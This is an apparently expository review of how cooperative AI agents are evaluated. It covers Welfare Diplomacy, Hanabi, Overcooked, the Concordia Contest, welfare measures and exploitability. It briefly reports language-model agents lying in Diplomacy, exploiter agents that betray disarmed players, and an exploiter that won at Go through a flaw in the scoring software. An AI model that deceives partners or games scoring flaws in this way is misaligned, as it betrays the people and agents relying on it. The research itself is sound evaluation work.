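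The researchers proved that disarming in any given year is a Nash equilibrium, with one exception, provided the players respond correctly to cheating. Waiting until the last winter to disarm is easy to sustain because each player's unit blocks the only route to its home centre, and a lone attacker cannot push it out. The only tempting way to cheat is to disband early for the extra point, and the others can respond by moving into the empty centres.

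Early disarmament takes more cooperation because it leaves everyone's centres empty. A cheater can keep its unit, build another and start taking its neighbours' centres. To make cheating unprofitable, the others have to rebuild and attack the cheater together. The better equilibria therefore require more cooperative ability, which makes the game suitable for testing it.

The exception is disarming two years before the end, which is year 8 in a ten-year game. A cheater who keeps its unit that winter and builds a second earns nothing that year instead of two points. In year 9 it can hold four centres with one unit and earn three points, and in year 10 it disbands and earns four. That makes seven points over the three years, compared with six for an honest player. If the game lasted another year, the others could take all its undefended centres and wipe out the gain. If the agreed date were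 year 9, the cheater would have only one year to recover the two points it gave up and could at best break even.

Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. A player gains nothing by cheating if the others punish it, but they might do better by not punishing, since keeping units lowers their score. A player whose own centres are safe may prefer to let somebody else deal with the attacker, and an attacker who expects this has little to fear. The proof also covers only one cheater at a time on an artificial board. The researchers conjecture that similar equilibria exist on the full map.

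A second toy board adds a bargaining problem, because two of the players can reach the same neutral centre but only one can have it. In a ten-year game where everyone disarms in the first year, the player who gets the centre earns 20 points and the other earns 10. Both outcomes are Pareto-efficient equilibria, but each player prefers the one in which it gets the centre. If both keep trying to move in, their units block each other, and each is left with one centre and one unit, which yields no points. The real map probably has disputes like this in the Balkans, where Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy can all reach some of the same neutral centres.

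### How the 2023 models played

Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models, all now old: OpenAI's GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude Instant 1.2, and Meta's Llama 2. In the main experiment, copies of the same model controlled all seven powers (self-play). Each game lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Most games required more than three million tokens (pieces of words) of prompts, so the researchers ran only five games per condition.

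The researchers scored the results by Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' payoffs and so drops sharply if anyone does badly. GPT-4 scored highest, and both it and Claude 2.0 beat a group of players that moved at random, but many of the other agents did not. No agent reached the upper limit, which the researchers set with a program that makes all players share out the neutral centres in the first year and then disband every unit. Under that program, six powers earn five points a year and Italy earns four.

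GPT-4's agents were peaceful from the start. In the five games that the researchers examined, they took neutral centres, soon began to disband units and did not rearm. They also hardly bargained. In one game, Austria said it would move towards Serbia and Bulgaria, Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria, and Austria gave way immediately. The rules may well create bargaining problems, but agents that give way this readily do not show whether they can bargain.

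Agents also took far fewer centres from each other than agents in standard Diplomacy did. In the standard game, GPT-4's agents planned attacks and sometimes lied. Austria, for example, told Russia it was moving its army out of Galicia to demilitarize the province, while planning to send in another army from Vienna.

The researchers present the lower rate of conquest as evidence that the new rules encourage cooperation, but the prompts for the two games also differed. The Welfare Diplomacy prompt included advice that players with strong peaceful alliances "might do well to actively disband" some of their forces. The standard game's prompt didn't, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the advice. The researchers tried removing parts of the prompt, but ran the full set of these trials only on Claude Instant 1.2, their weakest player.

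The evidence that the agents' conversations mattered is a little stronger. When the researchers banned messages, Nash welfare fell significantly, and it tended to rise as they allowed more rounds of messages per turn. The agents followed the basic rules about equally well in all of these conditions, so those that couldn't send messages weren't simply confused about how to play.

### The exploiters

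High welfare in self-play doesn't show that an agent can protect itself, so the researchers estimated exploitability, which is how much another player can gain by deviating against an agent's strategy. They replaced one or two of the seven players with exploiters, which at first played like ordinary GPT-4 agents. Once the other players had ten or fewer units left, or after three years, an exploiter switched to a program that other researchers had trained to conquer territory in standard Diplomacy. When it had captured more than ten centres, or when only two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disbanded its army and collected points. The researchers had first tried telling language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well.

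A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. When there were two, the less successful one gained less than a lone exploiter did, mainly because they had to share the conquered territory. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because the researchers played only one game for each choice of exploiters and reported the largest gain, which is likely to be higher than the typical one.

The transcripts show why the attacks worked. In one game, Germany had captured an English home centre and built three new units. France, which had one unit left, wrote to Germany, "I'm glad to see our peaceful coexistence continues." Austria noted in its private reasoning that Germany's aggression was worrying, then disbanded its last unit. In another game, Russia took every centre Turkey owned, and Turkey still described its own disarmament as a success in its reasoning.

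These agents learned only half of the toy equilibrium. They disarmed early but didn't punish the player who broke the peace, so that player had no reason to keep it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the missing half: an agent that is robust against exploitation stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other side isn't cooperating. A tester who looked only at the self-play scores would have ranked GPT-4's trusting players as the best cooperators in the study.

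### What the redesign left open

Human players might play the new game less peacefully than GPT-4 did. Mukobi and colleagues described the rules on several Diplomacy forums and asked what skilled players would do. Respondents liked the design and expected more stable alliances, but they thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and never deviate from it. They predicted that players would build up forces at the beginning, disarm heavily only towards the end, and sometimes betray each other late in the game. One suggested that a country could reach a defensive line no attacker could break, disband its spare units, and collect points regardless of what happened elsewhere.

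None of the respondents had played the variant, so these are educated guesses. If they are right, skilled play in Welfare Diplomacy involves more betrayal than the researchers hoped, and the games they observed were calm largely because of the models' own tendencies. The game has no established community of expert players who could check these guesses, which also makes it harder to collect the kind of human data that researchers used to build strong agents for the standard game.

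The researchers list several other limits. They had few games to work with, and they could not explain why welfare varied so much between models. They didn't pair agents with different kinds of partners, apart from the exploiters. Their scores also can't distinguish cooperation from collusion, which matters more when five players disarm and divide the other two players' territory than when all seven disarm. Finally, they don't know how well results from Diplomacy apply to real settings.

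Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later made the game one of six in *DSGBench*, a general test of strategic ability that also includes StarCraft II and Werewolf. They use the game to score planning, social reasoning and teamwork separately.

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used Welfare Diplomacy to study translation errors. Seven agents running on Google's Gemma 4 played five four-year games in each setup. Nash welfare was higher when the agents could exchange real messages than when they played in silence or received random messages. This supports the earlier finding on a much newer model, and the games with random messages help rule out the possibility that any messages at all would raise welfare.

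In some games, four powers wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, with a translation model in between. Welfare stayed fairly stable, but the number of failed orders and clashes between units varied more. Translation errors turned "disarmament" into its opposite 46 times. Games with more of these errors tended to have more failed orders (correlation 0.32) and more clashes (0.34), although Mohammed and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a cause. Their study included no exploiters, so it doesn't show whether newer agents would defend themselves better than GPT-4 did.

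A tester could look for that ability in the agents' moves as well as in their final scores. *M3-BENCH* (2026) calculates three relevant rates in repeated games. The retaliation rate is how often an agent defects right after its opponent defects. The forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates once an opponent that had defected returns to cooperating. The third is the share of defections in the last few rounds, which would pick up the late betrayals that the Diplomacy players expected. Tit for tat scores 100% on both retaliation and forgiveness, while an agent that always cooperates scores 100% on forgiveness and zero on retaliation. To apply these rates to Welfare Diplomacy, the tester would first have to decide which moves count as defecting. Seizing another player's centre clearly counts, but building a unit next to a disarmed neighbour could be preparation for an attack or a sensible precaution.

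## Choosing the partners: copies, strangers and people

GPT-4 agents did well at Welfare Diplomacy with copies of themselves but badly once an exploiter joined the game. An agent that cooperates perfectly with its copies can score close to zero even with a stranger who wants exactly the same result, because the copies share habits that nobody else knows.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a small game to show the problem. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without talking to the other. They score the lever's value if they both pull the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. The nine 1-point levers have no numbers, colours or order, so nothing in the rules distinguishes them.

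Self-play means that an agent plays with copies of itself, in training or in a test. An agent that learns this game by self-play will settle on one of the 1-point levers, since a copy always pulls the same one and the pair gets the full point. Which of the nine it settles on depends on accidents early in training. Now suppose two such agents from different companies meet. Whichever lever the first has settled on, the chance that the second has settled on the same one is 1 in 9:

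expected score = 1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0 ≈ 0.11

If both had pulled the 0.9 lever, they would have scored 0.9, about eight times as much. It is the only lever that two strangers can both single out from the rules alone. Pulling it makes sense even for a player who doubts that the other has worked this out. If the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the 0.9 lever yields 0.9p on average and a 1-point lever yields (1 − p)/9. The 0.9 lever is better whenever p is above about 0.11. Self-play training never finds this solution, because the 0.9 lever is a worse choice when the partner is a copy.

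Other-Play, the training method Hu and colleagues propose, fixes this by making the copy less predictable. Before each practice game, the program separately shuffles each player's labels for everything the rules treat as interchangeable. If an agent always pulls "lever 3", its copy's "lever 3" is now usually a different lever, and the agent's average score drops to 0.11. The 0.9 lever isn't interchangeable with any other, so pulling it still scores 0.9. If J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, ordinary self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged.

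Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the players have no labels to go by. Outside such games people usually do have such cues, and Other-Play is designed to ignore them. For example, strangers who have to meet in New York without agreeing on a place may both think of the same landmark, and people facing ten levers in a row might well all choose the leftmost.

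To measure how much agents depend on private habits, researchers use cross-play, in which they pair separately trained or separately built agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual calculation. A tester trains S agents and fills in a table with S rows and S columns, where XP(i, j) is the average score when agents i and j play together. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of everything else:

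self-play = (1/S) × Σ XP(i, i)

cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) × Σ XP(i, j), over all i ≠ j

In the lever game, agents trained by ordinary self-play score 1 in self-play and about 0.11 in cross-play. Other-Play agents score 0.9 in both. A tester who looked only at self-play scores would therefore prefer the agents that can't work with strangers.

### Hanabi and its private signals

The same thing happens in Hanabi, where the habits are much harder to spot. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards 1 to 5 in order, for at most 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out, say, all the blue cards in a partner's hand. Since hints are scarce, good players agree on what a hint means beyond its literal content, for example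 that the partner should play the newest card.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training) and the design of the neural network. One addition to ordinary self-play was training the agent to predict whether a card was playable. The scores are for two-player games.

| Training method | With a copy | With the other agents of the same method |
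|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column hardly changes, while the second ranges from near failure to near mastery. In one mismatch, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner, from another training run, took it to mean "play your second card".

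The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a strong self-play bot. They used each shuffled deck twice, once with each bot and with a different person each time. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

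The self-play bot in that experiment came from an earlier study and had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. So a good cross-play score with similar agents doesn't guarantee that a bot will play well with people. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that scores fell as the partners became less familiar. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs, and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a stand-in for human players.

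Most studies nevertheless vary only the seed, because having several teams write the same method from scratch would be very expensive. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut is misleading. They made 22 versions of the Other-Play training code, with different network designs and technical settings, and trained eight agents with each on Yokai, a cooperative card game meant as an alternative to Hanabi. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly even with copies. The remaining agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the coding details made no measurable difference. This result is reassuring, but the experiment covered only one game and one training method.

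### Overcooked and partners who adapt

Hanabi is a game of signals. In the video game Overcooked, players also have to keep out of each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version where two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

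Carroll and colleagues use an example to show why a wrong assumption about the other player does less harm in zero-sum games such as Go than in cooperative ones. An agent that assumes its opponent will play perfectly expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. If it makes the same assumption about a partner, it aims for a joint score of 8, but the team gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

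The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in small groups that practised together. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, built a simple model of a human cook from some of the recordings, and trained a third kind of agent with it. They built a second human model from the remaining recordings and paired all the agents with it. The self-play agents had played very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they struggled to match even a bot that only imitated people. Practising in a group didn't help much. Some of the drop was unavoidable, since people are slower than bots. But an agent that had trained with the second human model scored far higher with it, so part of the drop came from the self-play agents playing badly with that partner.

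In one kitchen, people used both pots, while the self-play agents used only the top one. An agent would wait for its human partner to bring soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents would go round in only one direction and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

Sixty people recruited online then played with the agents. The agents that had practised with a human model beat the others in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The advantage was statistically significant overall, though smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people narrowed the gap by adapting. For example, they learned which way an agent always carried its soup and kept out of its way. The bots that stood in for people in the simulations couldn't learn like this.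 A team score can therefore partly reflect the human partner's adjustments, not just the agent's ability to cooperate.

People also don't always try to do the task. The researchers dropped 41 games, including many in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. With those games included, the advantage over self-play agents fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). A tester should set the rules for excluding games before seeing the results, since exclusions can change the conclusion.

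*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) repeated this kind of test with 40 people and newer training methods. It recorded the score and the collisions per delivery, and asked participants how smoothly the teamwork had gone, which helps show who was adapting. Human-agent teams still generally scored lower than pairs of agents, which the study attributes to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

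### Programs written by language models

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that more capable language models were enough to beat earlier methods on two of the hardest benchmarks for zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with unfamiliar partners. Researchers had expected for several years that zero-shot coordination would require better training methods. The team gave coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would play it well with independently written partners. An agent could test its program with copies or with other partners it wrote itself, but it never saw the programs from other runs. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt, and the finished program played without further help from the model.

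In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a harder version in which teams can lose points, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 154 with copies and −55 with separately trained agents. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with copies and 137 with programs from its other runs. Programs by coding agents also had the highest scores in cross-play, where partners come from separate runs, in the other five kitchens. In Yokai with imperfect memory, Other-Play agents scored zero even with copies, while different programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 when paired with each other. Pairs of people averaged 5.7, though over only 25 games. Some coding agents' programs still scored lower with each other than with copies. In a kitchen where the players have to settle on a convention during the game, the scores of Claude Opus 5's programs dropped from 209 to 120.

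An earlier study with GPT-5.2 found that programs written by language models coordinated poorly even in simple tasks. Better models are only part of the reason Chirra and colleagues got better results. Weaker models did score lower in their setup, but the models in the earlier study also wrote each program in one go, without testing and revising it.

They also considered whether the models had memorized solutions. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method on them, and the coding agents also did well in two newly designed kitchens. It is harder to rule out an advantage that two unrelated agents wouldn't have: separate runs of a model were trained on the same texts and may settle on the same solution because of it. However, programs by different models also worked well together, especially those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Chirra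 and colleagues point out that people, too, rely on a shared understanding when they cooperate with strangers.

The goal in the prompt also mattered. When the researchers asked for the highest possible score with copies, the more capable models got higher self-play scores but also a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. When they asked for programs that work with strangers, the same models did better with strangers. So a large gap may come from the tester's instructions rather than a lack of ability.

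The Hanabi results are more detailed, because Chirra and colleagues tested each method with four kinds of partner. Two kinds were bots from outside the study. Other researchers trained the first kind on more than 147,000 games between people. The second, the community-made Will-Hanabi bot, follows written conventions that human players use. All scores are out of 25.

| Agent | With a copy | With other runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows written conventions |
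|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more random exploration | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief training | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, rules and conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

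The agents in the second row score almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, which is the usual measure of success, but they do no better than those in the first row when paired with bots trained on human games. Off-belief training teaches agents to read a partner's moves without assuming a private code. Its agents do much better with those bots but still fail with the bot that follows written conventions. Evidently, an agent can play well with some people and badly with others, because different groups have different conventions.

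Telling Claude Fable 5.1 about the written conventions raised its score with the matching bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Knowing the conventions didn't help with the bots trained on human games. The agent in the last row combines two approaches. It is a neural network that learned by self-play, with a small penalty whenever its choices differed from those of GPT-6 Astra's program, which was informed by the conventions. This agent was the best partner for both kinds of outside bot.

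No live people took part, and bots can't adapt the way the cooks in Overcooked did. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

### When the language model is the player

A language model agent that chooses every move itself has not practised millions of games with its copies, so it has had less chance to develop a private code. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models from 2025 and earlier on Hanabi. The best scored about 15 to 18 with copies of themselves, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. The researchers also added one Grok 3 Mini agent to teams of o4-mini agents. With copies, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, whereas the scores of the 2020 self-play bots had collapsed in mixed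 pairs. On a team of five, a single Grok agent raised the score by about 1.7. Ramesh and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because it comes from one pairing of models.

In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), where two agents had to agree on a path through a maze, OpenAI's o3 did worse with a weaker partner than with its copy, even though it could veto bad moves. The score also depended on who spoke first. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one exchange, o3 copied its partner's looser style. Testers who pair different models should therefore run every pair in both speaking orders.

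Copies aren't always the easiest partners either. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to pick the same action, which helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to differ, as when two people meet in a corridor and one has to step aside. Two players who each flip a coin would choose differently half the time, while two copies that both reason their way to the first option never do. Models may also communicate differently depending on the partner. In a bomb-defusal game, *GPTNT* (2026) found that models on average spent more of their time sending messages when the partner was a different model.

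These players all wanted the same result, but in a social dilemma, the partner also determines whether it is sensible to cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models in several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, nearly always defected, and every pair that included it ended in mutual defection. With it as a partner, the same larger models' cooperation rate fell from 100% to almost zero, which was a reasonable response to a partner that kept defecting. So a cooperation rate means little unless the tester also reports who the partners were.

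### Residents and visitors

Melting Pot, a suite of simulated environments that Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2021, made the partners an explicit part of the test. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) explains the approach and adapts it to language models. Each scenario has a substrate (the environment and its rules) and a background population (the other agents in it). The agent under test is called the focal agent. The tester can change the population while keeping the rules fixed to see how much of a result was due to the partners.

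The tester can combine the two groups in two ways. In resident mode, most of the players are copies of the focal agent and a few come from the background population. If the background players are cooperative, this mode tests whether the focal agents can keep cooperation going. If they aren't, it tests whether a few uncooperative players can ruin it. The exploiter games in Welfare Diplomacy tested this. In visitor mode, the focal agent is in the minority, typically alone, among background players. This mode tests whether an agent can recognize and adopt the customs of a group it has just joined.

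An agent can pass one mode and fail the other. Suppose five drivers each meet every other driver once and score a point whenever both keep to the same side. The focal agent always keeps left and the background drivers always keep right. In resident mode, each of the four focal drivers meets three copies of itself and one background driver, so it scores 3 out of 4. As a lone visitor, it meets four background drivers and scores 0. A more flexible agent, which keeps to whichever side it last saw others use, would do well as a visitor after its first meeting. But four copies of it might keep switching sides, because none of them sticks to one side for the others to follow.

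### The Concordia Contest

Smith and colleagues used this approach in the Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024 with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind. Concordia is software for text-based worlds that work like tabletop role-playing games. An agent writes the action it is attempting, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens and tells the players. Each character has its own memories and personality.

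The contest used five environments. Before it began, the organisers labelled each with the skills they expected it to require.

| Environment | What the players do | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Talk, then play rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub coordination | Agree on a pub with friends who have different favourites, though some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information, using social networks |
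| Haggling | Negotiate fruit prices over several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher pay or work and earn wages | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, and get the villagers to support it | Negotiation, persuasion |

There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All agents ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers limited how often an agent could call it. The teams wrote only the code around the model, such as its memory and the questions it had to answer before acting. These rules kept richer teams from winning with a better model and meant that differences in score came from the agents' design.

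During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that were new to them, with different times, places, group sizes and background players. The background players followed patterns common among people, such as naive generosity, stubbornness, or cooperating only with those who cooperate. The organisers scored each agent by its own results. They designed the environments so that an agent could do well only by finding and using opportunities for mutual gain. A few of the final scenarios also contained uncooperative groups, to check that agents didn't let others take advantage of them.

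The average score was 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 is the best. The score measures how good the result was, not how often agents cooperated. If results in a haggling scenario could range from a loss of 2 coins to a gain of 8, a score of 0.426 would mean a gain of 2.26 coins. Scores depended heavily on the scenario, and the average in one came close to 0.9. Only five of the 25 agents did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Most of the rest did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse.

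Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the organisers had expected a need for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues also estimated each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, that is, at noticing when someone isn't cooperating and imposing a suitable penalty.

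With only five environments, these estimates are less precise than they look. Only the reality show was labelled as requiring agents to follow conventions, and only the pub game was labelled as requiring coordination. Anything else that made either environment difficult would appear in the analysis as a lack of the matching skill. The persuasion label applied to every environment except haggling.

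Some teams tried to exploit the difference between the two modes. An agent called Sherlock looked for copies of itself and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. Secret AIgent also tried to recognize its copies and cooperate with them. They finished 23rd and 20th out of 26, both below the baseline, which came 16th. Two entries are too few to prove that the idea is bad, but recognizing copies does little to help an agent that spends many of its games as a visitor.

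The contest's results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards. It sometimes produced meaningless output, and participants complained that their agents said one thing and then did another. A low score may therefore mean that the model lost track of the game, rather than that it was unwilling or unable to cooperate. The coding agents' success in Overcooked and Hanabi doesn't show how newer models would do in this contest, because players in those games have no reason to betray each other.

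Several participants also reported that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overfitting, meaning teams had tuned their agents to the practice scenarios. The teams made 878 submissions, which gave them many chances to do so. But the practice scenarios had contained only cooperative background players, so some of the drop may have come from facing tougher ones in the final. The final scenarios were also variations on the same five environments, so even a good score wouldn't have shown that an agent could handle a new kind of dilemma.

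The organisers ended with a round of cross-play in which the five top-ranked agents and the baseline played each other. MegaMind, which had ranked first, chose among several "expert" personalities to counter whoever it was facing. It fell to last place, below the baseline, when ranked by Elo, a rating system from chess. The winner, previously fourth, looked for common ground between the other players while also considering its own expected profit. Other ways of combining the same results put MegaMind fourth of the six, so how far it fell depends partly on the ranking method.

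## Scoring and ranking the agents

MegaMind's rank in the final depended partly on how the organisers combined the results. Testers face a similar choice when they turn the payoffs of a single game into a score. Suppose three pairs of agents play the same game, in which a pair that reaches no agreement gets nothing. The first pair ends with 6 points each, the second with 10 and 3, and the third with 13 and 0. Here are their scores on three common measures of welfare:

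| Outcome | Total | Product | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| 10 and 3 | 13 | 30 | 3 |
| 13 and 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The total payoff ranks the equal split last and the other two outcomes as tied. The product of the payoffs and the worst-off player's payoff both rank the equal split first. These two measures can also rank outcomes differently. For example, an outcome of 10 and 4 has a product of 40, which is higher than the equal split's, but its worst-off player gets less than in the equal split.

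### Comparing the players' gains

Adding up the players' points makes sense only if a point is worth the same to each player. If the second player's points were worth twice as much as the first player's, the totals would be 18, 16 and 13, and the equal split would come first. The worst-off measure also needs a common scale, because the tester has to know who is worse off. If the second player's points were worth three times as much, 10 and 3 would become 10 and 9, and that outcome would rank above the equal split on this measure.

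The product avoids this problem, since doubling one player's points doubles all three products and leaves their order unchanged. But it depends on the disagreement point. Mukobi and colleagues, who scored Welfare Diplomacy this way, give the general formula:

Nash welfare = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff and dᵢ is its disagreement point. If the first player could have earned 5 points without any agreement, the three products are 6, 15 and 0, so the outcome with payoffs of 10 and 3 becomes the best. Mukobi and colleagues set every disagreement point to zero, so the whole game scores zero if any player ends on zero.

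Smith and colleagues describe how the protocol behind the Concordia Contest avoids comparing gains. The designers decide beforehand which strategies count as cooperative, and the focal agent's score depends on the proportion of players who use them. This only shifts the difficulty to labeling the strategies, since the score is only as good as the designers' labels.

### Why a welfare score needs a second number

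An agent that always yields can raise the group's total while making itself worse off. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* gives figures for a game in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. A greedy program always claims everything. A yielding program claims the items it values more than the other player does, asks for half of those they value equally, and leaves the others.

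Two greedy programs earn 82.5 points each. When a yielding program meets a greedy one, the yielding one earns 68.3 and the greedy one 141.7. Replacing one greedy program with a yielding one therefore raises the total from 165 to 210 and the product of the two payoffs from about 6,800 to about 9,700. Of the three measures, only the worst-off player's payoff falls, because the yielding program earns 14.2 points less than the greedy one it replaced. Its partner has no reason to stop being greedy. The product would also fall if the tester set the disagreement point at 82.5, which is what each player gets when both are greedy.

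The same study trained an agent to cooperate with cooperators and to be greedy with greedy players. Against the greedy program, the pair earned 82.0 and 86.5, a total of 168.5. By that total, the trained agent looks much less cooperative than the yielding one. But it earned 109.8 on average with a copy of itself, so a player facing it does better by cooperating than by being greedy.

Group scores can also hide lasting differences in how well individual members do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into mixed groups of five that announced their moves before making them. Only some of the models treated announcements as commitments. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten, so the researchers compared the models' payoffs within each group.

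### Defining exploitability

The second number is exploitability. For two players in symmetrical positions, it is:

exploitability of π = max over σ of u(σ, π) − u(π, π)

Here π is the tested agent's strategy, σ is any strategy the other player might use, and u(σ, π) is what that player earns by using σ against π. Exploitability is the most the other player could earn against the agent, minus what they would earn by using the agent's own strategy. If it is zero, two copies of the agent are in a Nash equilibrium.

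Axelrod's game of 200 rounds shows why a tester needs both numbers. In this version, the players know when the last round is.

| Strategy | Total with a copy | Most another player can earn against it | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1,200 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Tit for tat | 1,200 | 602 | 2 |
| Always defect | 400 | 200 | 0 |

The best way to exploit tit for tat in a 200-round game is to defect only in the last round. Welfare alone can't separate tit for tat from constant cooperation, and ranking the three strategies by exploitability alone would put constant defection first.

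An opponent can still hurt an agent that has low exploitability. A program that always defects against tit for tat earns 204 instead of the 600 it could get by cooperating, but it also cuts tit for tat's score from 600 to 199. The formula measures the attacker's gain, so it doesn't capture attacks that lower both sides' scores.

### Why testers report only what their own exploiters achieved

The best σ is easy to work out in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a large game, an exact calculation is impractical because it has to go through every position that play can reach. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, note that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. They propose freezing the agent's strategy and training a second agent, the exploiter, to beat it. The exploiter's gain is a lower bound on how much the agent can be exploited, since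 a better exploiter might gain more.

They measured how far such a bound can fall below the true value by using simple poker strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate. The trained exploiter found 69% of the true value against a player that always calls and 99% against one that moves at random. An older method designed for poker found 99% and 65%, respectively. So a tester should try several exploiters and report the largest gain, playing enough games with each to keep luck from deciding which gain is largest.

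A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an early version of a program but failed against later versions. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never happened to win a first game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the exploiter beat a strong program by steering the game into final positions that the program misjudged. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win, but the scoring software left them on the board. How an exploiter won is therefore worth checking, as well as how much it won.

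Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training the exploiter needed. A strong chess program with one hidden flaw and a program that always resigns get the same exploitability score, although the first is much harder to beat.

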